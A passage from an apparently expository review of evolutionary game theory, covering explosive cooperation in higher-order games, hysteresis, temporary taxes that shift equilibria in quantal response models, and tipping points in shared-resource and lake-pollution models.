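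In a group of three, a player can also face one cooperator and one defector. Cooperating then pays more than defecting, by half of a parameter a. Civilini and colleagues varied q, the share of a player's games that involve three people. For a = 1, the relative payoff of cooperating with random partners is

g(x) = −0.1 + 1.2q × x(1 − x)

This has the same form as Helbing and Lozano's group pressure, with a cost of 0.1 and 1.2q in place of 2K. A stable outcome with 50 per cent cooperators therefore appears when q reaches one third, and the share of cooperators rises to 70 per cent at q = 0.4 and 91 per cent at q = 1. Physicists call the sudden appearance of a large cooperative state *explosive*. In simulations of random hypergraphs with up to 1,500 players, the critical value of q was 0.334. For a = 2, the critical value is about 0.18.

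As under group pressure, full defection stays stable throughout. Cooperation collapses if q falls below one third. Raising q again restores it only if the share of cooperators is already above the threshold, which is 30 per cent at q = 0.4 and 9 per cent at q = 1.

A complete loop appears if the sucker's payoff S changes instead, for example because an authority compensates cooperators whose partners all defect. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, worked out the outcomes for all combinations of S and q. If q is below 1/11, cooperation appears gradually as S rises above zero and disappears the same way as S falls. If q is larger, there is a loop. At q = 1/3, a population of defectors keeps defecting until S reaches 0, when cooperation jumps to 73 per cent. If S then falls, cooperation declines to 50 per cent at S = −0.1 and then collapses.

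The well-mixed formula already has two stable outcomes, so none of this requires a network. Groups of three are not necessary either. In Villegas and Meloni's model, only pairs interact, but two cooperators who meet leave behind a short-lived memory that leads defectors to cooperate. Defectors who encounter this memory leave another one, which discourages cooperation. With suitable rates, the model has the same stable outcomes, jump and threshold. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) also notes that abrupt jumps with two stable outcomes are common wherever cooperation reinforces itself. The jump alone is therefore no evidence that people play in groups.

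### Games that get worse when people defect

*Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025) adds a second source of feedback to this model. A pair or group with fewer than two cooperators switches to a poorer version of its game, in which a player with a cooperating partner gets e less. It switches back when at least two members cooperate. With pairs only and random partners, the relative payoff of cooperating is ex − 0.1. This is the straight-line model with feedback strength e, so full cooperation sustains itself without an incentive if e is larger than 0.1.

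Groups of three change this in two ways. The table shows the stable outcomes that the equation gives for a = 0.2.

| Loss e in the poorer game | Only pairs (q = 0) | Only groups of three (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | defection only | defection only |
| 0.1 | defection only | defection, or 79 per cent cooperation |
| 0.2 | defection, or full cooperation | defection, or 85 per cent cooperation |

At e = 0.1, the cooperative outcome appears at q of about 0.48, where cooperation jumps from zero to 59 per cent. At e = 0.2, two outcomes are stable at every q, and the share of cooperators needed to reach the cooperative one falls from 50 to 15 per cent as groups of three replace pairs. But above q = 0.5, some defectors always remain in the cooperative outcome, because a single defector in a group with two cooperators can exploit them without making the game worse.

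In simulations with 5,000 players, most results matched the equation. At e = 0.8, however, defection disappeared completely when most games had three players, although it is stable in the equation. The threshold there is only about 5 per cent for q = 1, and the simulations' occasional random switches of strategy, together with local clusters of cooperators, can push the share of cooperators above it.

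These simulations, like those of Civilini and colleagues, started from many different shares of cooperators. This is enough to find two stable outcomes, but it does not trace a hysteresis loop.

### Where the groups are

Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, traced a hysteresis loop by raising and lowering the multiplication factor r in steps of 0.02 without restarting the population. Their players play public goods games in pairs and in threes. The return in a group of three grows with the square of the number of cooperators, so the third cooperator adds five times as much as the first. If partners were random and every player played the average number of games, full cooperation and full defection would both be stable for r between about 2.3 and 3.2.

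Two networks had the same pairwise links and the same number of three-player groups. In one, the groups were random. In the other, the three players in each group were also linked in pairs, like friends who all know each other. The network with random groups produced a clear hysteresis loop, and most populations ended near full cooperation or near none. When the players in each group were also linked in pairs, the loop was much narrower and populations ended at many different levels of cooperation.

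To test the reason, Rao and Huang placed cooperators in a population of defectors. When only 10 to 20 per cent cooperated at first, cooperation survived more often in groups of friends than in random groups of three, especially if the cooperators belonged to many groups. When 30 to 50 per cent cooperated at first, random groups often spread cooperation to nearly everyone, but groups of friends rarely did. Groups of friends overlap, which protects a cluster of cooperators but also keeps its influence local. Replacing a fifth of these groups with random ones was enough to bring back the two separate outcomes. Civilini and colleagues found an even stronger effect on regular lattices, where a cooperative state could still exist but bistability disappeared.

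Hubs can instead create bistability. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture in which three quarters of the games have two players and a quarter have three. In the two-player games, the second cooperator adds half as much as the first. In the three-player games, each further cooperator adds 1.5 times as much as the one before. With random partners, cooperation rises smoothly from zero to full as the benefit-to-cost ratio goes from 2.18 to 2.67, with only one stable outcome at each ratio. Hypergraphs in which everyone plays equally many games behaved the same way, which Llabrés and colleagues attribute partly to their copying rule. On scale-free hypergraphs with 2,400 players, which have hubs, cooperation began at lower ratios and changed in jumps, and some ranges of the ratio had two or more stable outcomes.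 This is a second case, with a different game, in which the pattern of links creates the bistability.

The starting positions of cooperators also mattered. Llabrés and colleagues began with 5 per cent cooperators and placed them either on the players with the most games or on those with the fewest. Cooperation spread to everyone at a clearly lower benefit-to-cost ratio than with random partners when it started from the best-connected players, but needed a higher ratio when it started from the least connected. An authority that can recruit only a few cooperators at the start would therefore need a smaller incentive if it recruited the best-connected people, and its usual incentive could be too small if it recruited the least connected.

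## Temporary taxes that move a population to a better equilibrium

The incentives discussed so far make one option more attractive than the other. A tax that takes the same proportion of everybody's payoff doesn't change which option is better, so people who always pick the better option would ignore it. But if people choose partly at random, such a tax can push a population out of a bad equilibrium, and the population can stay in the better one after the tax ends.

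### Choosing the better option most of the time

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced *quantal response equilibrium* to describe players who choose better options more often but not always. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, explains it through errors of judgement. Players see each payoff with a random error, choose whatever looks best, and assume that everyone else does the same. In the most common version, the logit, the share y of people who choose option W over option S satisfies

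ln(y/(1 − y)) = (payoff of W − payoff of S)/T

Here T is the temperature, the measure of randomness that Adami and Hintze used. If W's payoff is 1 higher than S's, 73 per cent of people choose W at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and nearly everybody at T = 0.1. When payoffs depend on what others do, they depend on y. An equilibrium is then a share y that satisfies the equation when the payoffs are calculated at that same y, and there can be several.

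A learning rule called *Q-learning* brings players to such an equilibrium without their having to calculate it. Each player keeps a score for each option, moves it a little towards the latest payoff, and uses the logit rule to choose between options based on their scores. At T = 0, the resulting dynamics are the replicator equation.

A tax at rate τ on all payoffs multiplies the difference between the two options' payoffs by 1 − τ. Because choices depend on that difference divided by the temperature, the tax has the same effect as raising the temperature from T0 to T0/(1 − τ). An 80 per cent tax, for example, multiplies the temperature by five. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018), the authority raises the temperature from T0 to T by setting the tax rate at 1 − T0/T. It can refund the revenue in equal amounts without changing the effect, because a refund that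 does not depend on a person's choice does not change the difference between the payoffs.

### Leaving a wasteful technology

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applies this to investors who choose between a wasteful technology, W, and an efficient one, S. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. If y is the share of investment in W, then with normalised payoffs a unit invested in W earns y − γ and a unit invested in S earns 1 − y, where γ, between 0 and 1, is the extra cost of W. Each unit earns 1 − γ if everybody uses W and 1 if everybody uses S. But when everybody uses W, the first investor to switch to S earns nothing, so the population stays with W.

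The payoff difference is 2y − 1 − γ, and the equilibrium condition becomes

ln(y/(1 − y)) = (2y − 1 − γ)/T

When T is close to zero, this has three solutions: nearly everybody on S, nearly everybody on W, and an unstable mix close to y = (1 + γ)/2. As T rises, the wasteful equilibrium moves down and the unstable mix moves up until they meet. At that point the two sides of the equation touch without crossing, so their slopes are equal. The slope of the left side is 1/[y(1 − y)] and that of the right side is 2/T, which gives

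T = 2y(1 − y)

Above this temperature only the equilibrium with a majority on S remains. This is a fold, and the paper's title uses the older name, catastrophe, from the work of the mathematician René Thom. (Harré and colleagues recount that catastrophe theory never won a lasting following in economics.)

In the main example of Leonardos and colleagues, the wasteful share is 69 per cent just before the tipping point and 15 per cent just after it. Putting y = 0.69 into the two equations gives a critical temperature of about 0.43 and γ of about 0.04. The next table shows this example as a tax rises and then falls, for investors whose temperature is 0.1 without tax. The payoffs are averages per unit invested, before tax.

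| Tax rate | Temperature | Wasteful share, tax rising | Wasteful share, tax falling | Payoff, tax rising | Payoff, tax falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 67% | 0.3 | 94% | 4% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 81% | 12% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 48% | 48% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When the wasteful equilibrium vanishes, only 31 per cent of investment has moved to the efficient technology, but that technology still takes over. The population does not go back when the tax ends, because the efficient equilibrium exists at every temperature down to zero. Unlike the fines in earlier sections, this tax has only one tipping point, and repeating it would change nothing.

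In theory the authority could impose the tax in one step and remove it in another. Leonardos and colleagues allow for a longer sequence of rates because tax law may permit only gradual changes, and the population must have time to settle at each rate. Lowering the tax gradually also makes it harder for a disturbance to undo the change. At a 90 per cent tax, people choose almost at random and the wasteful share is 48 per cent, only four points below the share that separates the two outcomes once the tax is gone. If the rate falls in steps, the wasteful share drops to 12 per cent by the time the tax is down to 75 per cent.

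Leonardos and colleagues have cryptocurrency in mind as an application. Bitcoin relies on *proof of work*, in which computers compete to secure the network by using up electricity. *Proof of stake*, in which participants put up units of the currency instead, uses far less electricity. A larger network is safer, so each miner does best to stay where the others are. Leonardos and colleagues propose a temporary tax on exchanges between any cryptocurrency and ordinary money, the same for proof-of-work and proof-of-stake currencies. A rise in electricity prices during that time would help, since it would raise γ and so lower the critical temperature.

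### Different taxes for different groups

The players in this example are all alike, whereas Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, give each of two players its own temperature and tax rate. They derive the logit rule from information theory and suggest that a player's temperature reflects how much effort it takes to work out a good choice.

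Raising a player's tax can benefit that player. The tax makes the player's choices more random, but the other player's response can more than offset the loss from choosing less precisely. Wolpert and colleagues use this effect to find sequences of small tax changes that each raise both players' expected payoffs. When the rates return to their starting values, the players are at an equilibrium that is better for both. These payoffs are measured before tax, so the players benefit along the way only if the revenue is returned to them.

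They then compare three ways of choosing the next small change:

- Under "anarchy", each player adjusts their own rate to their own advantage.
- Under "socialism", a regulator picks the change that most increases the sum of the two payoffs.
- Under the "market", the players bargain, and the result is the change with the largest product of their two gains.

From several starting points, anarchy always gave the lowest discounted total of payoffs. The market did better than the regulator if near-term payoffs counted for much more than later ones, and worse otherwise.

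All three procedures look only one step ahead, so they can miss good routes that begin with a loss. In a coordination game where the players prefer different outcomes, Wolpert and colleagues trace a route on which one player gains throughout while the other loses first and gains later. The player who loses early could demand compensation, so Wolpert and colleagues suggest a subsidy financed by a bond that both players repay at the end. If players bargain over a whole route in advance, the agreement has to bind them, because bargaining again halfway along would generally lead to a different route.

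Yang and colleagues work out which taxes are needed and in what order. In their example, two groups each choose between two options. If both choose the first option, the first group gets 10 and the second group gets 2. If both choose the second option, they get 5 and 4, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The temperature without tax is 1.

The second group pays a 50 per cent tax throughout. At the start, the first group is untaxed and only 5 per cent of it chooses the first option. The authority raises the first group's tax to 80 per cent, which leaves only one equilibrium, and then lowers it to zero. Afterwards, 99.7 per cent of the first group chooses the first option.

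The second group's tax matters because its members prefer the old outcome. If their temperature is below about 1.44, which corresponds to a tax of 31 per cent, the first group follows them back to that outcome as its own tax falls. So the authority must remove the first group's tax before the second group's.

Once nobody pays tax any more, the logit equation gives the first group a payoff of 8.8, up from 4.9 before the scheme, while the second group's payoff falls from 3.9 to 1.8. The total is higher, but the second group's loss is permanent, so a bond that covers only early losses would not help it. It would need a lasting transfer from the first group, whose gain is large enough to cover the loss. The transfer would leave the new equilibrium intact if the second group received it whatever its members chose.

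### How high the tax has to be

A tax below 100 per cent has no effect on people who always take the better option, because it only multiplies whatever randomness their choices already have. The table shows the tax rate needed to reach the tipping point in the two-technology model, for different temperatures before tax.

| Temperature before tax | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 31% | no tax needed |
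| 0.1 | 77% | 66% | no tax needed |
| 0.05 | 88% | 83% | no tax needed |
| 0.01 | 98% | 97% | 76% |

In some cases no tax is needed, because the ordinary randomness in players' choices is enough to destabilise the wasteful technology. Elsewhere, the required tax rates are mostly far higher than governments could easily impose, and they are highest where the two technologies are nearly equal. The required rates may also rise over time. Zhang notes that in many experiments players' choices become less random with experience, and a population that has used the same technology for decades has a lot of experience with it.

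The required tax rates would be somewhat lower if investors could not deduct their costs. In the model, the tax applies to the payoff after the cost γ is subtracted, whereas a tax on cryptocurrency sales would apply to revenue before electricity costs are subtracted. The extra cost of W would then be larger relative to after-tax revenue. At a temperature of 0.1 and γ of 0.04, the required rate falls from 77 to about 71 per cent. At rates above 96 per cent, even investors who never choose at random would leave W, because they would lose money.

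A more basic doubt is whether smaller payoffs make people choose more randomly. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested the prediction that behaviour changes when all payoffs grow or shrink together. They used two-player games whose only equilibrium has both players mixing their options, and found little support for the prediction. A version of the theory in which players differ in how randomly they choose fitted the data significantly better. Games with one equilibrium cannot show lock-in, so the result does not refute the tax proposal, but it undermines the link between tax and temperature on which the proposal depends. Leonardos and colleagues leave laboratory and field tests of their scheme to future work.

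Leonardos and colleagues answer doubts about the model mainly with two theorems. The first adds an error to the payoff difference and lets that error depend on the state of the population in any way. The scheme still works if the error is always smaller than both γ and 1 − γ. With γ at 0.04 and an error of up to 0.02, the authority would have to raise the temperature to about 0.45 instead of 0.43. The result is reassuring when one technology is much better than the other, but when the difference is 4 per cent, an error of 4 per cent is already too large. They also show a case with larger errors in which the share of the population using W may never drop below half, however high the temperature.

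In the basic model, the value of a technology grows with the square of the money invested in it. The second theorem extends the result to network effects with any power γ above 1. A temperature of one half is always enough, so the authority does not need to know γ, though it does need to know how random people's choices are and how large their payoffs are. The critical temperature falls as network effects become very strong, because a divided population then loses more.

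Neither theorem addresses welfare during the transition. In the example, the average payoff before tax falls from 0.96 to 0.55 as the wasteful share approaches 69 per cent, because a divided network is worth little to anyone. The permanent gain afterwards is 0.04 per period, so each period spent near the tipping point cancels about eleven periods of that gain. The population also stays there for a long time if the tax only just exceeds the critical rate. Counting only the investors' payoffs, the scheme is worthwhile only over a long horizon. The case for it is much stronger if W harms outsiders, for instance through pollution, and if the better technology is better by a wide margin.

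The model also fixes the total amount invested, but under a tax of 77 per cent many investors would take their money elsewhere. That would make both networks less valuable, which would bring the tipping point closer (the effect of γ and T depends on their size relative to the network's value) but increase the losses. Leonardos and colleagues leave open what happens if people respond to the tax by changing the cost γ.

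### From coordination games to social dilemmas

A temporary tax moves a population from one existing equilibrium to another. In the basic model's terms, the efficient technology has a cost c of 1 − γ and a feedback strength κ of 2, so it can sustain itself without an incentive once enough people use it. Cooperation cannot sustain itself without an incentive in a strict social dilemma, such as the usual example with c = 1 and κ = 0.6.

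In that case the logit equation has only one solution at each temperature T. The share of cooperators rises smoothly with T but always stays below one half. The tax produces some cooperation by making people less responsive to their own advantage. Cooperation is 14 per cent at T = 0.5 and 31 per cent at T = 1, and it disappears along the same path when the tax ends.

A temporary tax can still be useful alongside a lasting fine. Suppose the temperature without tax is 0.05. This much randomness narrows the hysteresis loop of the basic model, so that cooperation starts at a fine of 0.83 instead of 1 and collapses at 0.57 instead of 0.4. At a fine of 0.75, a population of defectors keeps defecting. A temporary tax of about 47 per cent on all payoffs, with the fine deductible, then tips the population into cooperation, after which the authority can lower the fine to just above 0.57. The tax reduces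 the fine needed at the start, but the population must continue to fund enforcement.

This works only if the fine is above 0.7, the level at which the threshold share of cooperators is one half. When all players are alike, high temperatures push the population towards an even split, and from there it goes to whichever outcome has the larger basin of attraction. That outcome, which economists call *risk-dominant*, is the better choice for someone who has no idea what others will do, but it can be the worse outcome for everyone. Leonardos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an efficient technology that is both risk-dominant and better.

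Cooperation often lacks the first of these properties. In the earlier example with κ = 1.2 and c = 1, full cooperation survives without any incentive, but the threshold share is 0.83. A general tax would destroy cooperation once the temperature passed about 0.05, and ending the tax would not restore it. An authority that taxed a cooperating community heavily for an unrelated reason could accidentally cause such a collapse. Yang and colleagues prove a matching result for two groups. If both groups' own incentives favour one equilibrium at least as strongly as the other, no sequence of taxes on the two groups can move them to that other equilibrium, even if it has the higher total payoff. This is because the effect of temperature depends on what people themselves gain by switching, not on the benefits their choices bring to others.

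When two groups have different payoffs, the selected outcome need not be the risk-dominant one. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, study what happens when randomness falls slowly from its maximum, at the same rate for both groups. For one variant of the model, they prove that the selected outcome is the one with the larger sum of square roots of what each group would lose by deviating alone. Zhang finds that this rule is also a good approximation for the logit. In the example where one outcome gives the groups 10 and 2 and the other gives them 5 and 4, risk dominance compares the products and finds a tie, since both are 20. The sums of square roots are 4.6 and 4.2, so equal taxes on both groups, raised very high and then lowered together, should also lead to the first outcome.

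Sometimes the best outcome is not an equilibrium, as in a social dilemma. Yang and colleagues consider a game in which one player can take almost everything from the other for a tiny gain. The two payoffs add up to about 1 at the best equilibrium, but would add up to 2 if that player refrained. A heavy tax on the player makes the tiny gain irrelevant, so the player refrains about half of the time and the total rises to about 1.5, but only while the tax is in place.

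When players can punish, a temporary change in randomness can have lasting effects in a social dilemma. Zhang analyses a game in which one player decides whether to help the other at a cost a, and the other decides whether to punish a refusal. Punishing costs α and takes β from the player who refused. If everyone always chose the better option, punishers would gradually give up and helping would end. With some randomness, refusals become so rare that punishers lose almost nothing, and about half of them remain. Neutral drift produced the same share in Hintze and Adami's simulations.

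Starting from random choices and slowly reducing the temperature, the population ends up helping if

2β > 4a + α + √(8aα + α²)

If helping and punishing cost the same, the fine must be more than four times the cost of punishing. At exactly four times, helping rises to 70 per cent while choices are still fairly random, then disappears as they become less random. A high enough tax, slowly withdrawn, could therefore establish cooperation permanently, but only where people can already punish each other that effectively, and only while their choices remain slightly random.

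## Cooperation tied to a shared resource

An authority decides when fines and taxes change, but the payoffs of people who share a fishery or a pasture also change with the state of the resource. Overfishing shrinks the stock, and the size of the stock then affects how much each fisher gains by fishing less. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, call models with this kind of feedback *eco-evolutionary games*.

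### How behaviour and the resource affect each other

Let x be the share of people who use the resource sparingly, the cooperators of this model. Let n be the state of the resource, where 0 is the level it settles at if everyone overuses it and 1 the level if everyone holds back. The replicator equation governs behaviour, but the relative payoff of holding back now depends on both x and n. The resource moves towards the level that matches current behaviour:

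dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x, n)

dn/dt = ε(x − n)

The number ε is how fast the resource changes relative to how fast people change their behaviour. In this form, the second equation describes a pollutant that decays at a constant rate. For a stock that regrows, such as fish, the equation gains a positive factor that depends on n, but the possible outcomes are the same.

The payoffs shift in proportion to n from those of a poor resource to those of a rich one. Four numbers then describe the game:

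| | Being the first to change | Joining everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from overusing a rich resource (a "gold rush") | G₁ | G₂ |
| Gain from holding back when the resource is poor (an "environmental movement") | M₁ | M₂ |

Any of them can be negative. The relative payoff of holding back is

g(x, n) = (1 − n)[(1 − x)M₁ + xM₂] − n[xG₁ + (1 − x)G₂]

If M₁ and G₁ are both negative, nobody gains by being the first to change, so general overuse of a poor resource and general restraint with a rich one are both stable. A constant reward δ for holding back raises M₁ by δ and lowers G₁ by δ. Overuse therefore stops being stable when δ rises above −M₁, and restraint stops being stable when δ falls below G₁. With M₁ = −0.8 and G₁ = 0.3, for example, a population needs a reward of 0.8 to leave overuse, but restraint then remains stable until the reward falls below 0.3. Neither tipping point depends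 on ε, but if the resource changes slowly, an authority has to wait longer at each step to know where the population will settle.

If M₁ and G₁ are both positive, neither extreme is stable, and the population usually settles at a mix. It can instead cycle forever if G₂ and M₂ are also positive, G₂M₂ exceeds G₁M₁, and the resource changes slowly enough. In one of the paper's examples, G₁ = 2, G₂ = 1, M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 3. The mix has 58 per cent of people holding back, and the equations imply that it becomes unstable when ε falls below about 0.065. Overuse then spreads long before the damage shows, and people keep holding back long after the resource has recovered.

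If only one of G₁ and G₂ is positive, the speed of the resource can determine which outcomes exist. For example, with G₁ = −1/8, G₂ = 4, M₁ = 2 and M₂ = 1, general restraint is stable at every speed. If the resource responds quickly, a mix with 41 per cent holding back is also stable, and most populations reach it. When ε falls below about 0.26, a cycle replaces the mix. If the resource is slower still, the cycle disappears too, and every population ends at general restraint.

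Ordinary harvesting does not produce this variety of outcomes. In the standard model, what a unit of effort earns depends on the stock but not directly on what others do, so G₁ equals G₂ and M₁ equals M₂. Tilman and colleagues show that when high effort is profitable with a rich stock and unprofitable with a poor one, the only outcome is a stable mix. A price that falls as the total catch grows does not produce cycles either, because it affects all harvesters alike. Cycles can appear if people get better at a method as more of them use it, since this rewards doing what others do. Hysteresis in a fishery therefore requires some feedback other than those through the stock and the price.

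### A community that over-harvests when the stock is low

In Richter, van Soest and Grasman's *Contagious cooperation, temptation, and ecosystem collapse*, this extra feedback comes from social pressure. In their model, N people have the sole right to harvest a stock X, which regrows at the rate rX(1 − X), so its natural level is X = 1. A person who puts in effort e harvests qXe and sells it at a price P. Crowding costs that person ve times the community's total effort. Nobody can put in more than ê, their available working time, because members may not hire outsiders.

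Cooperators each put in an equal share of the effort that maximises the community's current income. This is PqX/(2vN), or ê if that is smaller. Defectors put in whatever earns them the most, which is all of ê unless the stock is very low. When a cooperator meets a defector, there is some chance that the defector converts. Cooperators in turn defect more often the further their income y_C falls below a defector's income y_D. The number of cooperators C therefore changes by

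dC/dt = αC(N − C)/N − βC(1 − y_C/y_D)

where α is the strength of social pressure and β the sensitivity to temptation. If people have no other source of income, y_C/y_D is simply the ratio of their efforts.

Scarcity raises the temptation to defect because only cooperators cut their effort when the stock shrinks, which widens the income gap between them and defectors. More people then defect, fewer cooperators are left to persuade them to return, and the stock shrinks further. This continues until extra effort is no longer profitable even for defectors. Neither the stock nor the spread of the norm has two stable states by itself.

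Richter and colleagues give a numerical example with N = 100, P = 50,000, q = 0.01, v = 1, r = 0.8, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens as the available working time ê rises and then falls. It gives the stock as a percentage of its natural level.

| Working time ê | Cooperators, ê rising | Stock, ê rising | Cooperators, ê falling | Stock, ê falling |
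|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.65 | 85% | 24% | 85% | 24% |
| 0.70 | 63% | 23% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.72 | 47% | 21% | 1% | 14% |
| 0.73 | 1% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Up to ê = 0.606 there is no dilemma, because the community does best if everyone works all the time they have. Above that value, cooperation declines steadily as ê rises. The remaining cooperators harvest less to make up for the defectors, so the stock barely changes and gives little warning of collapse. At ê = 0.726, about a third of the community still cooperates, but any further increase leads to collapse through a fold, like the one in the boat game.

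Cooperation recovers only when ê falls below 0.691, about 5 per cent under the level at which it collapsed. It then jumps back to 67 per cent and becomes complete again only at 0.606. Richter and colleagues chose these numbers to show every regime in one diagram, so the narrowness of the loop is specific to this example. Better equipment and a larger community have much the same effect as more working time, so an authority trying to undo a collapse would have to reverse those increases too.

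Another option is to strengthen social pressure. With ê fixed at 0.71, the formulas imply that the norm collapses when α falls below about 0.089 and recovers when α rises above about 0.108. A campaign to restore the norm therefore has to make persuasion about a fifth more effective than it was when the norm failed.

After a collapse, the level of cooperation can be a misleading guide to how close a community is to recovery. If people can also earn wages elsewhere, more working time (ê) raises everyone's wage income by the same amount, which narrows the relative gap between incomes. Cooperation then rises slightly as ê grows, even though the community is moving further from recovery. Policies that bring the community closer to recovery lower cooperation at first.

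Cooperation is more likely to collapse when cooperators are far-sighted. If they consider future harvests as well as crowding, they harvest less at every stock level, so the income gap is larger and cooperation collapses at a lower ê. Richter and colleagues suggest this is one reason real communities solve crowding problems more easily than overfishing.

If members could hire as much labour as they liked, instead of being limited by their own working time, only the depleted state would remain. The model also assumes that everyone knows the size of the stock and the best level of effort, but Richter and colleagues argue that it is enough for cooperators to harvest less than defectors and cut back when the stock falls. The result is theoretical, and they do not estimate how strong the pressure or the temptation is in an actual fishery.

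### When a natural tipping point helps

Nobody in the fishing community considers the risk of collapse when choosing how much to harvest. People who know that a tipping point exists may stop before reaching it. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 2013 that knowing about a tipping point can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game (recounted in Wagener and de Zeeuw, 2021, *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points*).

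Wagener and de Zeeuw (2018), in *The Tipping Game*, had already analysed a case with two users of a lake. Each chooses a constant amount a of pollution and gets the payoff ln a − cs², where s is the stock of pollution in the lake and c is the weight of the damage. The stock settles at the users' combined emissions if these do not exceed 1. Above 1, the lake tips and the stock settles at the combined emissions plus 1. The users calculate their best choices rather than imitate each other, so an outcome sustains itself if neither gains by changing alone.

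When c = 0.2 and there is no tipping point, each user emits about 1.12, although both would be better off at 0.79. With the tipping point, both can emit 0.5, which keeps the lake just short of tipping and gives each a payoff of −0.89. Neither gains by emitting more, because the best higher level, 1, yields only −1.25. But if each expects the other to tip the lake, both emit about 0.90 and get −1.67, and this outcome also sustains itself. The users now have to coordinate, which is easier than resisting the temptation to emit more. Even if they coordinate on 0.5, they are no better off than in a lake that cannot tip, where they would also get −0.89.

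When c is below 0.14, each user gains by tipping the lake alone. Between 0.087 and 0.14, however, both would do better if neither did, so they need an agreement to hold back. At c = 0.1, for example, each user gets −0.79 if both hold back and −1.07 if the lake tips.

In standard models of environmental treaties, at most two or three parties can form a coalition that nobody wants to leave. The 2021 paper shows that a tipping point allows much larger coalitions, because a member who leaves may cause the tip. In its main example, ten users share a lake, and tipping adds 0.9 to the stock. The lake tips when total emissions exceed 1 and tips back only when they fall to 0.1. The table shows how large c has to be in each direction.

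| | Worthwhile for the group | Possible with a stable coalition | Possible without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lake from tipping | 0.094 | 0.233 | 0.377 |
| Tipping it back | 0.830 | 1.379 | 2.131 |

At c = 0.6, the users would keep a clean lake clean without any agreement, but once it had tipped, restoring it would not be worthwhile even for the group as a whole. At c = 1, restoring it would be worthwhile, but all ten would have to take part, and each would gain by leaving. Wagener and de Zeeuw describe such a lake as physically reversible but socially irreversible. When no stable coalition is large enough to keep a lake from tipping, the loss is small, because this happens only when the damage carries little weight.

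They found similar results in a more realistic lake model, in which pollution accumulates over time and the lake bed releases phosphorus. In an earlier study of that model with two users, only full cooperation could restore the lake.

Uncertainty about where the tipping point lies weakens its effect. In the two-user case, the conclusions do not change if the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 1.24. If the range extends to 2 and c is 0.12, the best joint plan accepts a 26 per cent chance of tipping, while the best outcome that the users can sustain without an agreement has a 75 per cent chance. Wagener and de Zeeuw are optimistic because coordination is still better than certain tipping, whereas Barrett was more pessimistic about uncertain thresholds. But a 75 per cent risk is still high, and the tipping points of real lakes and climates are seldom known to within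 a range as narrow as 1 to 1.24.

### Payoffs that depend on cooperation itself

If the resource responds very quickly, n stays equal to x and drops out of the equations of Tilman and colleagues. What remains is

g(x) = M₁(1 − x)² + (M₂ − G₂)x(1 − x) − G₁x²

Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same formula in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, using a model without a resource. The payoffs in their model shift from those of one game to those of another in proportion to the share of cooperators, as they might when reputations or norms respond to how people behave.

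Suppose defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the initial prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs shift towards a game where cooperating always earns 1 more as the share of cooperators x rises. Then g(x) = −0.5 + 1.5x, which is the basic model with c = 0.5 and κ = 1.5. The threshold share is one third, and a temporary reward of just over 0.5 establishes cooperation permanently.

The opposite shift, in which cooperation makes defecting more attractive, can give a single stable mix and no hysteresis. In one example from Quetti and colleagues, cooperating has the higher payoff when nobody cooperates, and defecting earns 1 more when everybody cooperates. The population settles at 34 per cent cooperators. At that point the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, and if they stayed fixed, 34 per cent would be an unstable threshold. Quetti and colleagues call such cases *chimera games*. A researcher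 who measured the payoffs there and treated them as constant would wrongly predict two stable outcomes and a hysteresis loop.

That mix is stable only if payoffs respond quickly enough to changes in the share of cooperators. When payoffs depend on the share some time earlier, it begins to cycle around 34 per cent once the delay exceeds about 4.2 time units. The delay has the same effect as a resource that changes slowly.

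Hysteresis can return if the payoffs respond weakly to the first cooperators and strongly to later ones. Suppose that when nobody cooperates, defecting earns 0.1 more against a defector and cooperating earns 1 more against a cooperator. As the fraction of cooperators, x, rises, the payoffs shift towards a dilemma where defecting always earns 1 more. If the shift is proportional to x, only full defection is stable. If it is proportional to x², a mix with 60 per cent cooperators is also stable, and a population reaches it if it starts with more than 10 per cent cooperators. A reward for cooperating slightly above 0.1 would move a population of defectors to about 67 per cent cooperation, which would fall only to 60 per cent after the reward ended.

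*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* contains a more drastic version, in which the payoffs change places completely as cooperation disappears. Write R for the reward, T for the temptation, S for the sucker's payoff and P for the payoff when both players defect. These are the payoffs when everyone cooperates. When nobody does, two cooperators would get T, two defectors get S, a lone cooperator gets P and the defector who meets one gets R. In between, the payoffs mix in proportion to x, and the relative payoff of cooperating is

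g(x) = (2x − 1)[(S − P) + (R − T − S + P)x]

The stable outcomes change at two values of the temptation, T = R and T = R + S − P. With R = 3 and S = 1, the path depends heavily on P.

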